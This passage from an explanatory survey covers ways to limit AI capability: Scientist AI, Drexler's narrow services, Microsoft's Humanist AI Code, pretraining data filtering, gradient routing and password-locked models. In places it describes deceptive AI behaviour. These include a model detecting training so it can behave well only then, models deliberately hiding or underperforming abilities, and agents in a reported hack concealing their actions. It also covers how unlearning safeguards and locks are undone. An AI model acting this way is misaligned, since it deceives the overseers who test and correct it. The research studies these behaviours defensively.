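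In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system how likely an event would be if nobody ever saw the answer, then having a second copy check whether publishing that answer would do harm. In the 2026 version, the system predicts what would follow from each possible announcement. If several announcements would come true, ordinary program code outside the network chooses among them by written criteria. Somebody still has to decide the criteria, but people can read and dispute them, which is better than leaving the choice to the network's weights.

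A user can also deliberately turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, as Aguirre warned about question-answering systems in general. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on guardrails, the law and security around the system. The safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, and anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the guardrail. Scientist AI therefore mainly protects against agency that nobody intended.

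Using a Scientist AI to supervise agents raises a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a cleverer agent might get round it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the objection that there is then little reason to use the untrusted system, because the trusted one has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run. People do want agents that can act as well as assess, but Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest in their 2025 proposal that the safest agent might be a Scientist AI deliberately turned into one, with guardrails around it. This largely concedes that the untrusted system is unnecessary.

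A language model might also pick up goals from human writing, because it learns to continue what people wrote, and people lie, flatter and try to stay alive. The remedy, called contextualisation, changes the data before training. If a flat-earth society claims on its website that the ground is accelerating upwards, the training data would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false. The system would then have to treat the claim's truth as one possible cause of the record, alongside others such as the author's motives, and estimate its probability. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as plain facts. Users would ask whether the claim is true and get a probability, whereas a language model might give them what a person would say.

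Contextualisation is a good idea, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what it must achieve, not an algorithm for achieving it. They assume that the distinction between a claim and a fact will carry over to subjects with few established facts, and they say that experiments must confirm this. A network might also hold beliefs that it can't put into words, and they accept that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting them. To avoid imitation, the full design would train a network from scratch. But the short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail, so any human-like goals the model had picked up could remain.

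### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop these ideas. Most of its published work on Scientist AI is theoretical. The 2025 proposal omits equations by design, the 2026 paper provides the mathematics, and neither reports an experiment with a trained Scientist AI.

LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with between 8 and 32 billion weights. While a model processed a chosen sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its internal signals, a technique called dropout, or added random noise to them. They asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish dropout from noise. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples,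 and its accuracy rose with the strength of the disturbance.

Developers have used dropout during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell dropout from noise might therefore be able to work out whether it is in training and behave well only then. The experiments don't show any model doing this, but they strengthen the case for a training process that gives a system nothing to gain from such behavior.

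In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. The 2026 paper suggests fine-tuning an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and contextualised data, as a cheaper test of whether this makes the model safer and better at reasoning.

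## Superintelligence limited to one domain: Drexler's services and Microsoft's programme

Scientist AI would have a broad understanding of the world and no goals. Another way to get superhuman help is to build many systems, each superhuman at one job. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for this at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Microsoft took up a similar idea in November 2025, when it set up a team to build what it calls "humanist superintelligence".

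### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from how people produce AI, whereas most earlier writers on superintelligence had imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. Developers do research, build something that performs a task and offer it as a service. Machines can gradually take over this work, including the research that leads to better AI. Drexler expected this to end in comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of services that together do nearly everything people want done, including developing new services, at a superintelligent level.

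This allows something like Good's intelligence explosion without a machine that rewrites itself. One system might propose a network design, another might train it and a third might test it, while people decide what to build next. A translation program built this way would have no part in running the process. Drexler argued that self-modifying agents would become less useful as they became easier to build, because by then people could get superintelligent help without them.

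Drexler used translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. A translator could outdo every human linguist and still do nothing except translate. He thought developers could enforce such limits, even on a network nobody understands, by controlling the information and resources that enter and leave it.

The capability limit applies to each service, not to the collection. A full set of services would probably count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. Drexler accepted this because he thought the classic danger came from agents with broad goals of their own, and he saw no need to build those.

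### A learner that knows almost nothing

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already described a way to make superhuman specialists. He assumed a bad situation: AI can improve itself rapidly, nobody understands its contents, companies are certain to use it, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. His plan has five steps:

1. Have the powerful system write the smallest program that can still learn about as well as it does.
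2. Teach copies of that program one narrow subject each, from material that people have audited.
3. Shrink each specialist again, so that it keeps only what its task requires and, if necessary, loses the ability to learn.
4. Start every new task from the same saved state, so that nothing from earlier tasks accumulates.
5. Connect the specialists to do practical work.

The "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length, a measure of simplicity. In symbols, the first step looks for the learner L with the smallest

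length(L), subject to score(L after teaching) ≥ s,

where s is a pass mark on a broad set of tests. (Developers now usually use "distillation" for training a small model to imitate a large one, which is a different procedure.)

Facts take up space and a good learner can acquire them later, so shrinking the system should remove them. An infant can learn any language but is born knowing no words, and no amount of intelligence would let it guess the contents of a Chinese dictionary. History and most of biology should disappear for the same reason, while mathematics and logic would largely remain. Plans for acting in the world should also disappear, because they have to contain facts about it.

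A hostile system might hide a plan inside parts that the learner needs. Drexler answered that the shrinking process could replace such parts with simpler ones that do the same job, which would remove the plan without anyone having to find it. This works only if the system doing the shrinking is honest. The first step therefore depends on Drexler's assumption that either AI will be able to improve itself before it becomes a dangerous agent, or developers can return to an earlier, harmless version and start again.

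The second step is what Drexler called knowledge metering, which means limiting what a system is taught. People can check the teaching material even if they can't interpret the network that learns from it. A system that designs hypersonic aircraft, for example, would be taught about structures, heat and airflow, but not politics. But a very good reasoner can work out things that nobody taught it. Drexler acknowledged that the extent of this could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when the material includes informal knowledge of the world. The system could use a series of aircraft orders, for instance, to infer something about how far the customer wants to fly. Starting each task afresh at least prevents it from combining clues across tasks.

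In 2015, Drexler saw the separation of learning from knowledge as ordinary practice, since a short training program and a large dataset produced an opaque network. Training programs are still short, but a large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples only after training on an enormous amount of text, so it gains its ability to learn quickly along with its knowledge. It isn't clear that anyone could remove the knowledge and keep the ability. Leaving a single dangerous subject out of a general model's training data is a more modest version of the same idea.

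### What Microsoft has promised

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs Microsoft AI. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted what his division could pursue. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced the division's new superintelligence team and described systems that "tend towards the domain specific", have limited autonomy and always remain subordinate to people. He argued that separate superintelligences, each focused on one field, would be easier to contain and align than one system that keeps getting better at everything. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

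These promises don't amount to a specification, because Suleyman listed no permitted fields, set no maximum level of autonomy and proposed no test. His first example, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, act and be productive, has a very general purpose. The other two, medicine and clean energy, better fit the idea of superintelligence limited to one domain.

In January 2026 Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman distinguished containment, which is roughly Bostrom's capability control, from alignment, which is closer to motivation selection. He called alignment without enforceable limits little more than "asking nicely", as NDTV Profit reported in *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*.

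Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 and opened it to public comment for six weeks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the code's requirements for human control. Models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. They may not set their own goals, give themselves more access, hide their actions from auditors or carry on after their authorisation expires. Neither the businesses that deploy a model nor its users can override these rules.

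This list is much more precise than the announcement, and testers could check several of its rules. But the rules limit autonomy and don't confine a model to one field, so a model that knew everything could still obey them. Microsoft also intends to train models to follow the Code, which by Suleyman's own distinction is closer to alignment than to containment. Guardrails and monitoring are supposed to help enforce it.

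Microsoft has started to turn the Code into tests. A first set of evaluations covers 15 behaviours, each broken into smaller features that a grader can score, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One scenario checks whether a system moving files stops when it should, without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. Other parts of the Code are still vague, and in its consultation Microsoft asked where the language was "too loose to evaluate", as ITPro reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

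The Code doesn't yet limit any product, because Microsoft has not trained its current models on it and plans to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the Code a "north star" and not a guarantee of how current models behave. By September 2026 Microsoft had released seven models of its own, which Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo* (2026) describes as specialised in voice, images, programming and security. The range also includes MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft advertises for complex problems in general.

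### MAI-DxO and AlphaFold

Suleyman's best evidence for superintelligence in one domain is a medical system called MAI-DxO. Microsoft tested it in 2025 on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description of the patient. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model with access to the case file revealed only the information requested.

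MAI-DxO got about 85 per cent of the cases right in its most accurate setting. A group of 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged about 20 per cent, though Suleyman described this average as a maximum, writing that human doctors "max out at about 20%". The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools, which is unlike normal practice, especially for a puzzling case. Suleyman added that doctors order many more expensive tests. The researchers did report costs about a fifth lower than the doctors', but in a less accurate setting that got 80 per cent of the cases right.

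The result is still impressive, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a superintelligence confined to medicine. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other models, and it has a general-purpose language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and the others challenge the leading theory, watch the cost and check the panel's work. The best results came with OpenAI's o3, a model that also writes software and answers questions about history. On its own, o3 solved about 79 per cent of the cases.

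So most of the diagnostic ability was in the general model before Microsoft added anything. Only the instructions and software around the model limit it to medicine, and anyone with ordinary access to o3 could use the same model for something else. If a hospital offered MAI-DxO through a form that accepts only patient records, the form would limit what patients and staff could do with it but wouldn't change the underlying model.

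AlphaFold's weights limit it to predicting protein structures. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, on about 170,000 known protein structures and large collections of protein sequences. It takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and returns the positions of the protein's atoms. It cannot write a sentence or express a plan, and removing every safeguard would not change that.

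| | AlphaFold | MAI-DxO with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limit is | In the training data, inputs and outputs | In the instructions and software around the model |
| How to check it | Inspect what the model takes in and puts out | Inspect the software, and control all other access to the model |
| What remains without the limit | A protein predictor | A general-purpose model |
| What a stronger model adds | Better protein predictions | Better diagnosis and better performance at most other tasks |

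AlphaFold should therefore stay limited to its domain even with more computing power, since training a larger version on protein data would not teach it to persuade anyone. People can still misuse the results of a system limited to one domain. Accurate protein structures, for example, could help someone design a toxin.

### When services join up

Suppose a company rents separate AI services for planning, programming, advertising and purchasing, and writes a short program that passes the output of each to the next. Each service stays within its own domain, but the combined system might be able to run a business.

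Drexler saw this problem in 2015, when he wrote that developers could combine safe specialists into a system with "effectively unconstrained" abilities. He also pointed out that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum of tasks that involve finding the steps to a given end. For engineering, he proposed a way to keep the specialists in their roles. One specialist would discuss requirements with the user, another would turn them into a formal description, and others would generate and test designs. The specialists would pass each other diagrams and specifications, and their only lasting memory would be a catalogue of past designs.

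In 2019 Drexler argued more generally that a system of many services has a different structure from a single agent, and that even a group of perfectly rational agents need not act as if it had one overall goal. Services can compete and check one another's work, and he considered collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt.

Joined services need not become an agent, but the argument does not rule out an owner deliberately connecting them into one, and owners of useful tools have commercial reasons to let them act. Drexler conceded that services would reduce the problem of controlling general AI without solving it, and that they could make dangerous agents easier to build. He left the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour to further study.

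Drexler's confidence about collusion looks weaker after July 2026, when roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called it "a warning shot", The Indian Express reported in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. But these agents all came from one company, whereas Drexler had in mind a variety of services that check one another. The incident doesn't settle whether such checks can work, but it is a reason to test them.

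### When general models do the specialist's job

A domain limit is also hard to keep when a general system does the job better. In 2023 Microsoft researchers compared GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. With careful prompting and no extra medical training, GPT-4 scored about 90 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with about 87 per cent for Med-PaLM 2. A company that can get better results from a model it already has will often see little reason to build a specialised one.

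Drexler argued that the best route to broad abilities is to combine well-focused ones, and he expected development to go that way. In language-based work, companies have mostly done the reverse over the past few years. They train one broad model and then direct it to particular tasks, which lets them spread its cost over many products.

Another of his replies, that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge, has held up better. He argued that a translator may even need to know a great deal about the world to translate well. A general model that does one job would then be an acceptable service. But the limit would then lie in how people use the model rather than in its weights, as with MAI-DxO, and the model would be capable of much more than it is used for.

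Limits in the weights are likely to last longest in fields like AlphaFold's, where the most useful data are measurements and ordinary text contains little of what the system must learn. They look least secure in medicine, law, business and personal assistance, where much of the relevant knowledge is written down and the work involves dealing with people.

Drexler argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines, since they can take a machine's advice and still decide for themselves. Suleyman was less confident about competition, warning that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He thought preventing this would take coordination among companies and governments. In a draft passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*, Microsoft accepts "compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability",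 but the draft doesn't specify how much of each the company would give up if a rival's general model started winning its customers.

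## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A company can sell a general model and still leave one subject out of its training data. The model should then be bad at that subject, however good it becomes at others. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, most of them without text on the subject, and then tried to teach it to those models.

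"Deep Ignorance" is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so the aim was a limit that would survive tampering better than a filter or a trained refusal.

### What the filter removed

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The final phase of training covered the last 50 billion tokens and used a larger share of scientific papers and practice questions.

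The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes, and about 92 per cent of documents do. The rest go to a classifier, a small network trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Building and running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

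The strictest version removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This cut 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. A looser version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96 per cent there. In one test, the deliberately crude blocklist caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it caught were harmless.

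### What the models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. Some of the questions can be answered without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, they didn't show the model the options together, and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

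| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strictly filtered model did no better than guessing when it couldn't see the answer options. It scored 35 per cent when it could, so it had kept either some knowledge or some skill at spotting bad options. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. But they weren't strong to begin with, scoring about 45 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, so a leading company can't infer how much general ability its best model would lose with the same filter.

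### Teaching the subject back

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Developers had struggled to make those methods last beyond several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and in 2026 the Singapore group still gave that figure for the best of them.

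Three hundred million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think finding good text to train on would be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable for pathogens, but it doesn't apply to subjects such as programming, where anyone can collect good text.

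*Deep Ignorance* also tried to make the gap in the models' knowledge last longer by teaching them false biology. This slowed relearning slightly, but the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because they made the vocabulary familiar. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text at intervals during training to adjust the model to suppress the subject, aiming to make it harder to learn later.

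Fine-tuning can also check whether the limit works. A model that scores low on a test may still have the ability, but if the ability appears only after a great deal of fine-tuning, the model probably never had it. Inspectors can search the training data for the blocked terms too, which is a more direct check than most limits allow. But the search shows only what the model was trained on, and fine-tuning tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried.

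### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with a language model's help and asked each one both alone and with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine would therefore undo much of the filter's effect.

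The researchers point out that anyone with a search engine could find the same text without the model. But a capable model could read fifty papers and explain them to a novice, which a search engine can't. The researchers also see a use for the weakness. A company that keeps a model's weights private could give trusted scientists a library of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

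Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, does help here by scrambling the model's internal signals whenever the model processes hazardous text, so the model can't use the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected the models against more kinds of attack than either method alone. No combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

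### Why removing knowledge later is shallower

Circuit breaking is related to unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. A leading unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to produce meaningless internal signals for hazardous text while leaving its signals for other text mostly unchanged. The model then gives useless answers on the hazardous subject, but much of the machinery that stored the facts is still in the weights.

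The clearest evidence comes from a test in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly began to answer the hazardous questions again, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The protected models can't have learned the answers from those articles, so they must have had them all along.

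Training spreads knowledge across a network in ways that nobody chose and that researchers still find very hard to trace. A developer could in principle find and delete the weights that hold a subject, but this is difficult, and models often relearn a removed concept quickly.

### Keeping knowledge in one place

The alternative is to decide in advance where in the network the knowledge will be stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this by changing how a model learns from a text. Normally the training program calculates how far to adjust each weight, then makes the adjustments. The calculated numbers are together called the gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of the adjustments, so that text on a chosen subject changes mainly a chosen part of the network. The developer deletes that part when training ends.

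Gradient routing requires labels, just as filtering does. Filtering seems simpler, but labels are never complete, and gradient routing can catch text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that the word "California" affected one number in its internal signals. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they had routed none of those words. They call this absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, related text tends to use that part and therefore trains it further. In their experiments on small models with incomplete labels, gradient routing removed unwanted knowledge better than filtering did.

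Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and set out to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer they reserved a small group of weights for the subject, and then followed three rules:

- An article labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
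- For some of the other articles, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole network as usual, including any biology that the labels missed.

After deleting the reserved weights, the researchers measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the model's knowledge of biology to the level of an ordinary model.

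| Method | Steps to recover | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The biology articles in the training data totalled about 137 million tokens. Restoring a model's knowledge of biology after filtering or masking took roughly two-thirds as much text, while the unlearned model needed about a tenth as much. Masking lasted as long as the strict filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences, but required about 5 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

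Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network when labels are missing. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as they raised the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models are tiny, though, and the researchers present the work as a proof of concept. They measured how well the models predicted text, not what anyone could do with the answers.

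Later researchers have extended the method. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives a network one core module for general knowledge and a smaller module for each restricted subject, so a company can offer the same model with different subjects switched on. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge, in models of up to 32 billion weights.

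*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts the harder task of moving hazardous knowledge into one part of a model that has already finished training. After the researchers deleted that part, the model still answered 64.3 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. This was before a further cleanup step, but it shows how much hazardous knowledge can remain elsewhere in the model when separation begins only after training.

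The maker of a routed model has both the full and the limited version until someone deletes the reserved weights. Routing can therefore limit what customers get without limiting the company.

### Whether filtering works better on larger models

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, so it can miss single sentences, such as one mention of food poisoning in an article about growing vegetables in water. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Models can learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

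They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the ratio was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one answer about bone cysts ended up repeating the word "bacteria". Performance on subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably decline.

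This is good evidence that filtering leaves larger models further behind, but the fine-tuning results are less encouraging. Relative to the computation used in their original training, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, whatever the method. Unlearning weakened fastest as models grew, so filtering's advantage over it increased. At the largest size, undoing unlearning took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing token filtering.

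A model with 1.8 billion weights is also small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. A filter that catches 98 per cent of the hazardous text lets through ten times as much when the training set is ten times larger. Shilov and colleagues cite work on poisoned training data which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous facts, developers will need better filters for every new generation of models.

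Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, although a developer can partly compensate by removing more text. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company that trains the most capable model in the world has no better model to label its data, though recognising that a passage is about viruses may not require one.

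It is also unclear whether results from language models apply to other kinds of model. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, which model genomes and proteins, left certain viral data out of training as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines how well this safeguard resists fine-tuning in biological models and how that resistance changes with model size. According to the paper, nobody had tested either before.

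A company under commercial pressure could easily reverse the filtering. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing subject later without starting again. They regard this as an advantage, because the developer could offer trusted users a version that includes the subject. Adding it would still be expensive for an outsider.

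### Facts that nobody wrote down

A filter that removes statements of a fact can still leave clues to it in the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can combine such clues during training. One model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris from hints spread across separate documents. Another, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the mathematical function that connected them. In each case, the model could give the answer without being shown the clues again or reasoning step by step.

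These are small puzzles, and the training data contained everything needed to solve them. Making a pathogen more dangerous, by contrast, depends on many facts that come from experiments and can't be worked out by reasoning about harmless biology. Still, a better reasoner can infer more from the same information, and O'Brien's models were weak reasoners. Drexler had the same worry about his narrow specialists.

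Rathi and Radford argue that a model would have to reason at length to work out a subject left out of its training, which would give a monitoring system much more text to examine. This helps a company monitor a model it runs on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

### Skills that belong to no subject

Hazardous biology is a good target for a filter because its facts are precise and come from a small, recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why their filter worked, while filters for toxic language have had mixed results. A model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

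Planning is even harder to filter out, because it appears in recipes, military histories, software manuals and detective novels, and has no vocabulary of its own to put on a blocklist. Removing every example would leave very little to train on, while removing only books about strategy would probably make no difference. The underlying problem, as Rathi and Radford describe it, is that their classifier finds tokens about a subject, while the ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at something, which may look unrelated. They suggest measuring the influence of each piece of text directly, but they haven't tried it.

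Even a perfect text filter might not stop a model from learning to plan, because developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can teach planning. Filtering therefore suits a limit on specific knowledge, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses, much better than a limit on general intelligence. A model that knew little about dangerous viruses could still be superhuman at nearly everything else.

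## Password-locked models: can tests find an ability that is held back?

A model trained without text on dangerous biology should do badly on a test of dangerous biology. A model that knows the subject well will also do badly if the testers don't get it to show what it knows. The models that O'Brien and colleagues protected by circuit breaking turned out to have knowledge that the test hadn't brought out.

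Anyone who checks a capability limit has to determine whether the system lacks an ability or has it but is held back. Similarly, a test ride doesn't show whether an electric bicycle has a weak motor or a strong one with a cut-off. Someone has to try to make it go faster. A formal proof can establish a limit on memory without such an attempt, but it can't establish that a system "cannot help plan a cyberattack". For limits like that, testers depend on elicitation, which means trying to draw the ability out. If they do it badly, a low score is weak evidence of what the system can do.

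### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers rarely know the full extent of what a model can do, so it is hard to measure how well elicitation works. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

They counted a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brought it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since a prompt nobody has tried might bring it out. The definition is also narrower than latent capability, because it leaves out further training and better tools.

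To lock a model, the researchers started with a strong model of about seven billion weights and a much weaker one. They trained the strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt began and ended with the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and to imitate the weak model on all other prompts. Most of those prompts contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would learn to answer at full strength only when given the right one.

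They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, called demonstrations, without using the password.

| Task | Problems | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | A few restored nearly all of the hidden ability |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | A few restored nearly all of the hidden ability |
| Explaining mistakes in programs | 3,726 | A few helped a lot, but even hundreds left a large gap |
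| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | A few hundred restored most of the hidden ability |

In mathematics, a locked model solved about 3 per cent of the problems without the password and about 45 per cent after training on 512 demonstrations. In every task except the multiple-choice questions, four demonstrations worked almost as well as 512, and a single one often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice task probably needed more because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full written solution.

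Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. A model locked in both programming and mathematics recovered both after training on one of them, even when each subject had its own password. Prompting was much less effective. Greenblatt and colleagues tried showing the models worked examples, guessing the password and using some simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), but only prompts very close to the real password helped.

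These results are encouraging for inspectors who are allowed to fine-tune a model. They also suggest that such a lock would be a weak safeguard for a company, because a customer with the weights could remove it by fine-tuning on a few good answers.

### When the ability stayed hidden

Fine-tuning often failed to recover the full ability when the demonstrations were poor. The researchers fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password, however many of its answers they saw. Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in its Claude 3 model by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens any conclusions drawn from that test.

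Good demonstrations can also fail if they are hard for the model to imitate. This probably happened with the explanations of programming mistakes, where the strong model had developed its own way of answering through reinforcement learning. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, but an inspector wouldn't normally have those answers.

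Reinforcement learning is an alternative when no good demonstrations exist but someone can recognise a correct answer. In one version, the researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the locked model's visible performance was good enough to start from. It worked less well in mathematics. A model that solves 3 per cent of problems gets about 19 right out of 640, so most of the 64 answers it learns from are wrong. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning failed because there were no good answers to reinforce.

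Both methods are therefore weakest on superhuman abilities, where a limit on superintelligence would matter most. People can't write good demonstrations of an ability that no person has. They can sometimes still recognise success, for example by using a computer to check a mathematical proof, but a superhuman political strategy would be much harder to recognise without trying it out.

A password is also an unusually simple way to hide an ability. The locked models were trained directly on the strong behaviour, which may have made it easy to bring back, whereas a real model's unused abilities might be spread over many situations. In a fifth, much smaller task, the researchers locked some models from the start of training instead of adding the lock afterwards. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, though still not much. A model that recognises a test may also perform badly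 on purpose.

The experiment assumed that the developer was honest. In a post about the work, Roger and Greenblatt add that a company determined to hide an ability could probably rig the fine-tuning as well. To rule this out, an inspector would need access to the weights and control over the training.

The 2024 models are now small and old, and researchers have since built stronger locks. *The Elicitation Game* combined a password with circuit breaking. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it in programming. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals directly, failed on the multiple-choice questions. An inspector who can only send prompts to a company's model might therefore miss an ability that fine-tuning would reveal.

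### What tools and memory add

Some of a model's latent capability appears only when someone connects the model to something else, such as a web browser.

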